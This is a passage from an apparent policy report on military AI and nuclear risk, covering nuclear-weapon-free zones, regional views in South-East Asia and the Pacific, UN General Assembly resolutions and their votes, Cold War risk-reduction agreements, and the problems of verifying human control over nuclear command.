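|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 | All five ratified |
| Rarotonga | South Pacific | 1985 | All but the United States ratified |
| Bangkok | South-East Asia | 1995 | None had signed by mid-2025 |
| Pelindaba | Africa | 1996 | All but the United States ratified |

Regions in nuclear-weapon-free zones can still be part of nuclear planning. None of the four treaties mentions AI or forbids members to host the sensors and communications that nuclear forces use. Australia belongs to the South Pacific zone, yet the joint base at Pine Gap receives data from American missile-warning satellites. If an American warning program misread that data, Australia would have helped to supply the data behind the error. An enemy trying to stop the United States from detecting missile launches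 would also have a reason to attack the base.

A promise not to use nuclear weapons against a country does not protect it from fallout or from the collapse of trade after a war elsewhere. The regions' nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties would matter more for AI if their members agreed on what foreign equipment they would host. They could, for example, require a government to tell its neighbours when it accepts equipment that sends data to a nuclear power's warning or targeting systems. A government that depends on that power for its defence would probably reject such a rule.

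### South-East Asia's exposure to the United States and China

Maritime security dominated the Asian discussion in 2024. Radio links often fail far out at sea, so navies want vessels that can steer themselves. Governments also insisted on testing imported systems in local conditions before accepting them.

The South China Sea also matters to the nuclear balance, because China bases missile submarines on Hainan, at its northern edge. The Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei have claims in the sea that overlap with China's. American forces have good reason to look for the submarines there, and China has good reason to stop them. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines and returned it five days later. The United States said the drone had been gathering ocean data. Such data can also help to find submarines. As both navies add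 drones, there will be more encounters of this kind, some of them close to countries that are not involved.

In early 2025 the defence ministers of the Association of South-East Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a joint statement on cooperation over AI in defence. ASEAN decides by consensus, and its members range from the Philippines, an American treaty ally, to Cambodia and Laos, which are close to China. Members can therefore agree on a statement about cooperation much more easily than on a rule about which systems a member may deploy or host. The statement also doesn't bind China or the United States, the two powers that worry the region most.

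Phar Kim Beng, a Malaysian professor of ASEAN studies, argued in the Malay Mail that AI threatens ASEAN's way of keeping peace, which is to slow disputes down through talks. If ships and missile batteries react in seconds, diplomats arrive too late. The evidence for this is weak so far, since the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was slow enough for diplomats to keep up with. His argument is stronger for the first minutes of an incident at sea, when a commander or a program may act before any minister hears of it.

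Phar wants ASEAN to write its own principles for military AI and take them to the ASEAN Regional Forum and the East Asia Summit. Those forums make sense because the United States and China belong to both. Defence ministers in the Americas have a similar opportunity because the United States is a member of their conference. The 2024 conference, which Argentina hosted, included a working group on responsible military AI.

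### The Pacific islands

In 2025, participants in the Asia-Pacific consultation noted that the Pacific islands were under-represented. Many also said they lacked money for this work. A small foreign ministry may have one official for all disarmament questions, who can't follow every summit and UN committee. As a result, neither summary sets out what Pacific governments think about military AI, but their absence doesn't mean they are uninterested.

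Pacific island states have reason to worry about nuclear weapons because of the tests carried out in their region. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and France carried out 193 tests in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1996. Britain tested weapons in what is now Kiribati. The Castle Bravo device, tested in 1954, exploded with more than twice the force its American designers had predicted, and fallout landed on atolls whose people had no part in the decision to test or in the miscalculation.

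This experience helps explain the Rarotonga treaty, which also bans dumping radioactive waste at sea, but it doesn't show what Pacific governments would want from talks on AI. They might put nuclear command first, or below illegal fishing and storms, which AI could help them deal with.

### Whether strategic stability concerns states without nuclear weapons

None of the states that voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on human control of nuclear command has nuclear weapons, but they evidently believe they have a stake in the subject. A distant war could harm them directly through fallout, lost food imports or an attack on a base they host. Whether they should put this risk ahead of other dangers is harder to say.

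Suppose nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would kill 5% of the people in a country far from the fighting, an average of 5 deaths a year per 100,000 people, while local violence there kills 10 per 100,000 a year. If military AI raises both risks by a tenth, it adds 0.5 deaths per 100,000 from nuclear war and 1 from local violence, so the local danger deserves more attention. If AI instead doubles the chance of nuclear war, it adds 5 deaths from nuclear war and still 1 from local violence, so nuclear war deserves more attention. Nobody knows the real figures, and the least certain is how much AI changes the chance of nuclear war.

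A government also has to consider which risks it can influence. If both risks rise by a tenth, better purchasing and training that prevented half of the added local violence would save 0.5 lives per 100,000 people. Diplomacy would have to remove all of the added nuclear risk to save as many, and nine other governments control the nuclear weapons.

This is the basis of the counterclaim that a nuclear focus draws attention away from local violence, dependence on foreign suppliers and a lack of trained people. Most states will buy or license their military AI, and Argüello (2026) warns in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* that a government may think it is acquiring a capability when it is "importing dependency". The supplier may control the updates, keep access to the data or have to obey its home government in a crisis. The product may also be poorly suited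 to local conditions. For example, a program trained on pictures from Europe could easily mistake a farmer's pickup truck in the Sahel for an insurgent's.

UNIDIR's buying exercise gives this some support. Participants played officials in a country facing an escalating conflict, with two months to buy three AI systems. For each system, they chose three of ten safeguards to prioritise. For electronic warfare equipment, 17% of African votes went to taking over all maintenance from the supplier, compared with 3% in Europe and North America. African participants also gave more of their votes to seeing the training data and test results (21%, compared with 7%). Yet many who wanted to take over maintenance said their countries lacked the staff to do it.

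The percentages come from a small number of voters. They are consistent with about 45 voters in Africa, 10 in Europe and North America, and only 8 or 9 in Latin America, where a single vote could change a result by four points. Afina warns against treating the percentages as regional positions.

There is less evidence that nuclear questions have crowded out other concerns. Her 2025 summary sorts the risks that states raised into nine categories. Nuclear and escalation risks share one category, while armed groups and limited capacity each have their own. Most of the discussion concerned law, purchasing and training. Competition for attention is a more serious problem inside small governments. Some states told UNIDIR that no ministry was clearly responsible for military AI, and others had trouble with visas or with documents written in English. A separate nuclear negotiation would add to their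 workload.

Some measures would serve both purposes. Argüello borrows from nuclear practice, in which operators record what material they hold and who controls it. She proposes that armed forces keep similar records of their AI systems, including each update and the company that made it, and agree in advance how to report a serious failure. With such records, an army could find out why its software picked the wrong house in a raid on a gang, and a navy could show a neighbour that a patrol boat had strayed across the border because of a faulty update.

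## The case for ranking military AI with nuclear risks

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy, and nuclear weapons have been on the diplomatic agenda ever since. Pakistan has come closest to asking for military AI to have a place beside them, but other governments and the UN Secretary-General have supplied parts of the same argument. Put together, it has four premises:

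1. Military AI could raise the chance that a state uses nuclear weapons.
2. The harm would reach countries that had no part in the decision.
3. Governments can change a system more easily before their armed forces field it and come to depend on it.
4. No existing forum deals with the whole subject.

On this argument, military AI should get nearly as much meeting time, staff and ministerial attention as nuclear affairs. It now gets far less. The Assembly's First Committee passed 63 texts in autumn 2025, which the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). More than 20 of them concerned nuclear weapons, and three dealt mainly with AI.

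### Priority without a treaty

The case for ranking military AI with nuclear risks depends mostly on how AI could affect the use of nuclear weapons. A missile-warning program kills nobody by itself, but a leader might launch nuclear weapons because of its output. The argument therefore doesn't require AI to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

The argument also doesn't imply that AI needs its own version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members give up nuclear weapons. Critics are right that AI is too general for that kind of control. No treaty could realistically keep image-recognition software from a country, because the same methods sort holiday photographs and read medical scans. But governments can make rules about individual uses of AI. They have done this with nuclear weapons too, through separate agreements on test explosions, hotlines and notice of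 missile launches.

The objection is still partly right, because software that finds trucks carrying conventional missiles will also find trucks carrying nuclear ones. Diplomats would therefore struggle to write a rule about nuclear uses without also restricting conventional targeting.

### Whether AI raises the chance of nuclear use

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except the United States and North Korea, sent their views for the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI. The report's summary combines these with the views of 24 other governments, without naming any government. Several states feared that faster operations or technical failures could cause miscalculation and unintended escalation, and several feared an arms race. Several also wanted people to keep control of nuclear weapons and worried about AI in nuclear command systems (NC3). The summary covers possible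 effects on strategic stability in one short sentence.

The summary also lists benefits. Several states thought that AI could help calm conflicts by improving awareness of a situation, or help monitor arms control agreements. The summary rarely indicates how many governments held a view and doesn't weigh the benefits against the dangers. It is good evidence that the worry is widespread, but it can't show how likely the danger is.

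Nobody has measured how much military AI changes the chance of nuclear war, and sceptics ask why governments should give priority to a risk of unknown size. Part of the answer is that ranking AI against older nuclear problems takes less information than it seems to. Let r be the proportion by which military AI raises the risk of nuclear war. Let a be the share of that added risk that a certain amount of diplomacy could remove. Let n be the share of the existing risk that the same diplomacy could remove if it went into older problems, such as limits on warheads. AI is then the better use of the effort when

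r × a > n

Talks on military AI and talks on warheads can be compared without knowing the chance of nuclear war or how many people it would kill, because both figures affect the value of the two kinds of talks equally. If AI adds a tenth to the existing risk and a year of talks could remove a fifth of that addition, the talks would cut the risk by 2% of its existing level. That is more than warhead talks would achieve if they cut the existing risk by 1%. If the AI talks could remove only a twentieth of the addition, the cut would be 0.5%, and the warhead talks would reduce the risk more.

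These numbers are illustrative, and estimates of r and a are as hard to find as estimates of the risk. The end of New START has probably lowered n, since the United States and Russia have no warhead limits left to build on. But the mistrust that blocks talks on warheads would also lower a.

The value of r could even be negative, because AI might prevent false alarms. This weakens the case for restricting AI in general but not the case for giving it attention. Suppose a program that filters out false alarms lowers the risk by 10%, and one that tracks a rival's missile trucks raises it by 10%. Together they leave the risk almost unchanged, but governments could lower it by keeping the filter and giving up the tracker.

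Even if all nine nuclear-armed states promised to keep humans in control, the promise would not stop any of them from using AI to hunt for a rival's missiles. This answers the objection that nuclear-armed states have already made such promises. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the General Assembly took note of commitments by China, the United States, France and Britain, and urged the others to make similar declarations.

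### How far the harm would spread

A nuclear war would harm countries that took no part in it, though estimates of the harm differ widely. In 2022 Xia, Robock and colleagues calculated that after a war between India and Pakistan, soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a famine that killed more than two billion people. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had modelled a smaller war between the same countries and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a global famine. The size of any famine depends heavily on how well modern cities burn, which nobody can test.

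Few other uses of military AI could do so much damage so far away. A drone with recognition software may kill civilians in the next valley, and a careless arms sale may pass it to insurgents across the border, but neither will ruin harvests on another continent. The argument from distant harm therefore supports giving priority only to uses of AI that affect nuclear war. These include warning and command software, programs that track launchers and submarines, and conventional targeting between nuclear-armed rivals, but not logistics software. Better control over drones in the Sahel may well deserve as much attention, but for reasons largely unrelated to nuclear weapons.

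### Acting before armed forces depend on AI

The history of missiles with several warheads supports acting early. The United States began deploying them in 1970, while it was negotiating with Moscow over strategic weapons. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union soon deployed its own. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser during the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought the consequences through earlier. A 1993 treaty would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never came into force.

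When governments act early on a new technology, they can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do, a problem the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. By the time they know, industries and armies depend on it. If diplomats wrote a rule about AI in missile warning today, it might forbid a program that would have prevented a false alarm, or miss a danger that nobody has noticed yet.

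It is already too late for governments to act before AI is adopted for some military uses. American commanders relied on it to rank targets in Iran, and Strategic Command uses it to interpret data. Governments have a better chance of acting early in nuclear command itself, where most have moved cautiously. But early talks can achieve little, as those of the expert group on autonomous weapons have since 2017.

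### Where governments discuss military AI

The General Assembly first took up the subject in resolution 79/239 of December 2024. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The First Committee had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it, although Russia later welcomed the resolution in its submission.

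In his report, Secretary-General António Guterres noted that most discussion of military AI had taken place outside the UN. He recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" to cover the whole subject. The collective summary shows why that was difficult. Some governments thought the expert group on autonomous weapons was the best place, but others replied that its mandate was too narrow and that not every state belonged to it. Others suggested the Conference on Disarmament, the Disarmament Commission, the Security Council or a new working group. Some opposed any new UN process for now.

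The Assembly settled on much less in resolution 80/58 of December 2025, which called for informal exchanges in Geneva. Governments and non-governmental organisations took part on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchanges as the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices. Their mandate, quoted on the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to share views on the Secretary-General's conclusions, proposed norms and next steps. Delegates had no power to negotiate or adopt anything, and UNODA then had to write a factual summary for the First Committee.

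The NPT review conference, the main nuclear forum, did no better in 2026. It failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The conference meets about every five years, so the next is due around 2031. Even an agreement there would not have covered every nuclear-armed state, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea says it has left.

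Governments have also set up a scientific panel to study AI's risks, but its mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 expert members in February 2026 over strong American objections (AP, 2026). A government that wants to know how tracking software affects a rival's nuclear posture still has to rely on its own analysts or on private researchers.

Since June 2026 states have had somewhere to discuss military AI, but they still have nowhere to negotiate on it. Ranking it with nuclear weapons might not change that. The Conference on Disarmament, which Pakistan prefers, meets for 24 weeks a year and has not produced a treaty since it negotiated the nuclear test ban in the 1990s. Any one member can block an item on its agenda, so three days of talks that most states want to attend could be more useful than a permanent item there.

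### Why AI in nuclear command won fewer votes

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, and resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command. Reaching Critical Will's tallies can be used to compare these two votes with those on other texts adopted the same day.

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban treaty | 176 | 1 | 3 |
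| Military AI (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Japan's steps towards nuclear disarmament | 147 | 5 | 26 |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The resolution on nuclear command received almost the same support as the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and far less than the other two AI texts. Nuclear texts lose votes when they make demands that nuclear-armed states have not accepted. The nuclear subject alone doesn't explain the low support, since the text on the test ban received the most support of all.

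The origins of resolution 80/23 support the same conclusion. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted its draft in October 2025, and all six belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan and Kiribati were both sites of nuclear tests. The Netherlands and South Korea, American allies that had hosted the first two summits on responsible military AI, presented the separate United Nations draft on military AI to the committee.

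The two texts also ask for different things. Resolution 80/58 asks for little beyond the Geneva meeting. Resolution 80/23 goes further in four ways:

- It demands human control and oversight of NC3 until nuclear weapons no longer exist.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice.
- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing forums.
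- It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

Neither resolution is legally binding. Even so, eight states voted against the paragraph that kept nuclear command on the agenda, and 44 abstained.

The paragraph on published policies may not apply to every country with nuclear weapons. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. If the sponsors used the term that way, the request doesn't apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The resolution mentions commitments to human control by the United States, China, Britain and France, but not by Russia.

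Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against resolution 80/23, according to the United Nations roll call. Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS report that China, India and Pakistan abstained. The other 41 abstentions came from states without nuclear weapons. The totals are consistent with many of America's allies abstaining but don't prove it.

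Mennesson and Harjani report that France, Britain and the United States explained their votes by saying that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. This is accurate, since the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as checking that states have dismantled their weapons. But the omission is a weak reason for Britain and France to vote against a demand so close to the policy that the same resolution quotes with approval. The text doesn't forbid AI in nuclear command, so both countries could keep using software to reject false alarms, as long as people oversee it. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

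Russia argued that the Assembly should not discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. Russia has a practical point, because only those states know how their systems work. But they have met as a group since 2009, and under Russia's argument they could delay everyone else's discussion indefinitely.

Pakistan thought the text was too narrow because it left out dangers beyond NC3. It also said the text overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and disclose information about them. These objections largely explain why Pakistan abstained even though it supports the principle behind the resolution. The first is also the best criticism of the resolution, because software that searches for a rival's launchers can operate outside the nuclear command system. The sponsors made the text easier to understand by limiting it to NC3,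 but they left out much of the danger.

### Whether UN oversight would hold back useful technology

The American delegation feared that resolution 80/58 would lead to central control of AI. Argentina, which abstained, had warned in its submission that premature rules could hold back legitimate defensive technology. A badly drafted rule could do that, but the resolution's three-day exchange of views imposes no restrictions.

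A later vote shows that many governments distinguish between discussing AI and letting the UN direct it. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). No EU member had opposed or abstained on the military AI resolution, 80/58, a year earlier. That resolution probably drew broader support because it asked for so little, and a proposal that gave military AI real priority would probably lose some of the 167 votes it received.

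### The autumn 2026 session

The First Committee met again in October 2026 with AI in nuclear command on its agenda. It also voted again on autonomous weapons, apparently with more support. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour, compared with 156 in the committee a year earlier.

The full Assembly voted on the committee's resolutions on 3 December, according to Akahata, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party. As of 5 December, no vote count for the texts on military AI or nuclear command seems to be available, so it is too early to tell whether any nuclear-armed state has changed its position. Voting on nuclear disarmament changed little. Japan's foreign ministry reports that its annual text passed by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions, almost the same result as in 2025. A big shift on AI in nuclear command would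 therefore be surprising.

### Deterrence and humanitarian law

Some supporters of disarmament distrust any discussion of AI and "stability" because it could make nuclear deterrence seem legitimate. Ray Acheson made the wider objection to deterrence in an editorial for *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* (2025), presenting governments with a choice between building bunkers for the "balance of terror" and building peace through disarmament.

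The sponsors of resolution 80/23 took care to avoid this implication. The text uses the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times and states that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. This wording allowed Mexico and El Salvador to sponsor a rule about human control, although several Latin American governments had worried about similar language at the 2024 summit on responsible military AI. It probably also lost the resolution votes among states that rely on deterrence. Indian analysts at the Observer Research Foundation see the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's main limits.

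Whether such wording is enough depends on what governments do with the time they gain. If better safeguards make nuclear weapons seem safe, leaders may feel less pressure to give them up. But poor safeguards have not led to disarmament either, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 persuaded no government to give up its arsenal. A state can also oppose nuclear weapons and still want the existing ones to have reliable warning systems.

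The concern about humanitarian law is harder to answer, because a weapon's effect on stability can conflict with its effect on civilians. Under Schelling's theory, a missile that can hit only cities is "good", but humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and favours weapons that can distinguish military targets from civilian ones. AI that makes missiles more accurate may save civilians in a conventional war but also make a rival fear for its nuclear forces. A forum could discourage such a system if it considered only stability, or welcome it without noticing the danger if it considered only civilian harm.

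So far, states have given humanitarian law higher priority than nuclear risks. The Secretary-General's summary lists 11 priorities that states proposed for future talks. The first is compliance with international law, particularly humanitarian law, and none of the 11 mentions nuclear weapons or strategic stability. States could give those two subjects much more attention before they displaced discussion of the law.

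Extra meetings on nuclear command could still compete for attention with current wars, and they would do nothing for people under bombardment. Acheson (2025) reported in another editorial, in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*, that most states in the committee's debates on new technology pleaded for an end to current conflicts, which armies are fighting with existing weapons. However, some of the work can address both nuclear risks and current wars. Many armed forces already review the legality of new weapons before using them. When officials review software that finds or ranks targets, they could also assess whether a nuclear-armed rival would see it as preparation for a first strike.

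## Proposed agreements and whether they can be verified

The main agreements governments could make on military AI are pledges of human control, crisis hotlines, notification of AI incidents, rules for encounters between uncrewed systems, exchanges of doctrine and testing practice, and limits on attacks against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Most of these are confidence-building measures, which use information, notification or contact to reduce mistrust and miscalculation but don't reduce the number of weapons. UNIDIR (2023) describes them as flexible tools that states shape around common interests. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make an AI-related crisis less likely from those that limit the harm once a crisis has begun. A rule about how close drones may fly is mainly useful before a crisis, and a hotline during one.

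### Two agreements from the Cold War

During the strategic arms talks that began in 1969, American and Soviet negotiators found that they both worried about accidental war. They set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline between their capitals, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Under the resulting accidents agreement, each government must immediately tell the other about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. It must do the same if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or it sees signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also give advance notice of missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction.

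The accidents agreement needs little change to cover AI, because its duties depend on what happens, not on the technology involved. If an enemy poisoned the data behind an American warning program and the program reported missiles that did not exist, Washington might have to tell Moscow. The agreement has no end date, but it binds only two countries, and each decides whether an event is dangerous enough to report. A government embarrassed by a false alarm has a reason not to report it.

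The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement was a response to encounters in the late 1960s, when American and Soviet ships bumped one another and aircraft made threatening passes over the other side's ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ships watching the other fleet must keep a safe distance, crews may not simulate attacks or shine lights at the other side's bridge, and each navy usually gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and the two sides meet every year to review incidents.

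The annual review still took place in 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the meeting. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and that postponing it might let Moscow say the agreement no longer held. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment outside the city.

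John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He was praising his own navy's work, but better relations between the two governments can't explain the result, because relations were bad in the early 1980s.

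The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement had several advantages. Neither navy wanted a collision, officers dealt directly with officers, and each crew could see when the other broke the rules. But according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the United States insisted on having no rules for submarines operating against submarines, the area that mattered most to the Americans. An underwater drone trailing a missile submarine today would probably fall outside the rules too.

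### What each proposal would change in a crisis

| Proposal | Danger it would reduce | Who must agree | Whether a rival could see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledge | Nuclear launch on a machine's judgement | All nine nuclear-armed states, though one can act alone | No |
| Crisis hotline | Misreading an accident or false alarm | Two rivals | Yes, if nobody answers |
| Notification of AI incidents | Mistaking a malfunction for an attack | Two rivals, with help from AI companies | Sometimes, afterwards |
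| Rules for uncrewed encounters | Collisions and attacks on drones | States whose forces meet | Usually, with its own sensors |
| Exchanges of doctrine and testing practice | Worst-case guesses about a rival's systems | Two governments, or their experts | Only in part |
| Limits on attacks against NC3 | Loss of warning or command before a feared first strike | Nuclear-armed rivals | It may find an intruder but not know who sent it |

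A pledge to keep humans in control works mainly inside the country that makes it, by giving officers grounds to object if a superior wants to automate a step. A rival that believes the pledge might also be slightly less afraid of an automated launch in a crisis. The pledge fails if the human merely approves whatever the software recommends, or if a later government changes the policy without announcing it.

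A hotline lets leaders ask what happened before they respond. A denial tells them little, because a government that had launched an attack would deny it too. Evidence or action is more convincing. The accidents agreement, for example, requires a country whose nuclear weapon is involved in an incident to try to disarm or destroy it before it does damage. Governments also tend to cut contacts when relations are worst. The United States and Russia suspended high-level talks between their armed forces in autumn 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and agreed to restore them only in February 2026, according to CBS News (2026). Officials could still arrange talks as needed, and Winkler notes that the two defence ministers spoke for an hour in 2022.

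The planned US–China alert channel would let each government notify the other of AI incidents. Notification helps when a government learns of a malfunction before its rival retaliates. It fails if the government doesn't know what its software did, or if admitting the fault would reveal a weakness. Good records would help with the first problem. Argüello (2026), in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, argues that auditable systems and incident-reporting procedures can make states more predictable even when they don't trust each other.

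Rules for uncrewed encounters would fill a gap in the 1972 agreement, which applies only to aircraft with crews. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* notes that this would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", arguing that the technology is ready for military use but governments can still influence how it develops. Such an agreement could set minimum distances, establish a signal to show that a vessel has no crew, and provide a contact for its operator.

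If state B sank state A's uncrewed boat, agreed rules would help A judge whether its own boat had caused the trouble. Governments may still want to remain free to harass drones, since this lets them object to surveillance without killing anyone. War on the Rocks also reports that in scenario exercises, confidence-building measures seemed likely to be ineffective once a full-blown crisis had begun. If so, the rules would help mainly by preventing the incidents that start crises. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), which covers uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, gives another reason to agree on the rules early, which is that most armed forces have little experience operating such systems.

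A could learn beforehand from exchanges of doctrine whether B's shore batteries can fire without an officer's approval. Experts can hold these talks when governments won't. The United States suspended its official strategic dialogue with Russia in 2022 (Deep Cuts, *Future Formats of Arms Control*, 2025). From January 2022 to December 2024, two research organisations ran a dialogue on nuclear risks among experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France (Future of Life Institute, *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain*, 2025). A later roundtable continued the work (GCSP, *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command*, 2025). But experts can't commit their governments, and armed forces may withhold the most useful test results because these show where a system fails.

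Limits on attacks against NC3 would reassure a leader that a computer fault in a crisis was probably not the start of a first strike. American–Soviet arms treaties from 1972 onwards set a partial precedent by banning interference with the satellites and other means that each side used to check compliance. New START included the same ban, which lapsed with the treaty. A ban for NC3 would be harder to apply, because an intruder who is only spying on a network may need the same access as one who means to disable it. Some satellites and radars serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an army might refuse to spare them in a war. A state might also have to tell its rival where a secret command post is in order to protect it.

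### Why software is harder to count than missiles

A long-range missile is large, must be built in a specialised factory and can be in only one place at a time. Satellites can count silos, and inspectors can look inside them. CNAS notes that AI is not a discrete technology like missiles or submarines. Anyone with access to an AI program can copy it in minutes, alter it overnight and store it on an ordinary computer.

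Random inspections are more likely to find forbidden missiles than forbidden software. Suppose a country hides missiles at 20 of its 100 bases. Inspectors who visit ten bases chosen at random have about a 90% chance of reaching at least one of the 20. Forbidden software needs only one server, and if that server is at one of the 100 bases, ten visits have a 10% chance of reaching it. Even if the inspectors chose the right base, technicians could move the software elsewhere and erase it from the server while the inspectors were driving from the airport.

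Inspectors can check a program by its digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole file. If the fingerprint matches that of an approved program, nobody has altered the file. But a match doesn't show what software other computers are running, or what the same computer will run after the inspectors leave.

### Confirming that no AI recommendation reaches a launch decision

If two nuclear-armed states agreed that AI could filter sensor data but could not recommend a launch or judge whether an attack was under way, an inspector would need a great deal of access to confirm that the other side was complying.

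| What the inspector would need to see | Reason | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Every route by which information reaches the leader, including briefings and phone calls | A recommendation could arrive by any of them | Command posts, and the links worth cutting |
| The code and trained models used on those routes | To distinguish a filter from a program that gives a verdict | Attacks that the software fails to recognise |
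| Fingerprints of the running programs, after every update | The approved version may not be the one in use | How technicians reach and change the system |
| Other computers used by the same staff | They could run a second program | Unrelated secrets |
| Records of past alerts, and access during the next one | Staff may act differently under pressure | How long the leader takes, and how much evidence a launch requires |

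Even all this would not be enough, because an intelligence analyst could ask a language model whether an attack was likely and then give the president its answer as a personal judgement. The inspector would see one person advising another. The two states would also have to agree on what separates presenting data from making a recommendation. A government whose intelligence agencies use AI widely might not itself know how much of a briefing came from software.

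A state would refuse such an inspection even if it was obeying the rule. Suppose the inspector learned that the leader needs ten minutes to decide and that a backup command post needs twelve to assume control. A rival with missiles that arrive in eight minutes could plan to strike before the leader decided or the backup took over. The inspection would lower F in the pre-emption inequality, which is what the rival would lose by striking first. It could therefore weaken crisis stability, which the rule was meant to protect. Mutual inspections would not solve this, because they would make both sides more vulnerable. Inspectors from a neutral country would reduce the problem only if both sides trusted them not to leak what they saw.

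It follows that a refusal is weak evidence of cheating, since honest and dishonest governments have the same reasons to refuse.

### Declarations, demonstrations and inspection of procedures

States could instead accept weaker checks that reveal less. The least demanding is a declaration in which a government spells out what the existing pledges omit, such as what evidence must reach officers without passing through AI. Officers, legislators and journalists could then compare the policy with what they knew of the practice. This works less well where none of them can speak freely. A new government can also abandon a declared policy. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and permits "any lawful use".

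A state could show more by inviting foreign officers to a mock warning centre to watch the crew respond to a convincing but false attack report from the software, check the radars and reject it. The host would choose its best crew and an easy case. The visitors could make the test harder by picking the scenario themselves, but they would still learn only that the crew can overrule the software in an exercise.

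Inspecting procedures is probably the most useful of these checks. Visitors could read training records and duty rosters, and confirm in a replica of the warning centre that raw radar data reaches the crew on a separate line. They would not need to see the code or the conditions for a launch. This works because the rule requires something to be present, and inspectors can find a separate radar line and a second officer much more easily than they can prove that no AI is in use anywhere. The replica might differ from the real centre, though.

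Such checks should change a rival's mind only a little. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is keeping its pledge, and expects 60% of honest states and 30% of cheating states to admit visitors. An invitation would raise its estimate to 67%, and a refusal would lower it to 36%. Passing a missile inspection that 95% of honest states and 10% of cheating states would pass would raise the same 50% to about 90%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why partial checks could support a pledge that a state has its own reasons to keep, and would be too weak to support one that it would gain a lot by breaking.

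### The summits on responsible military AI

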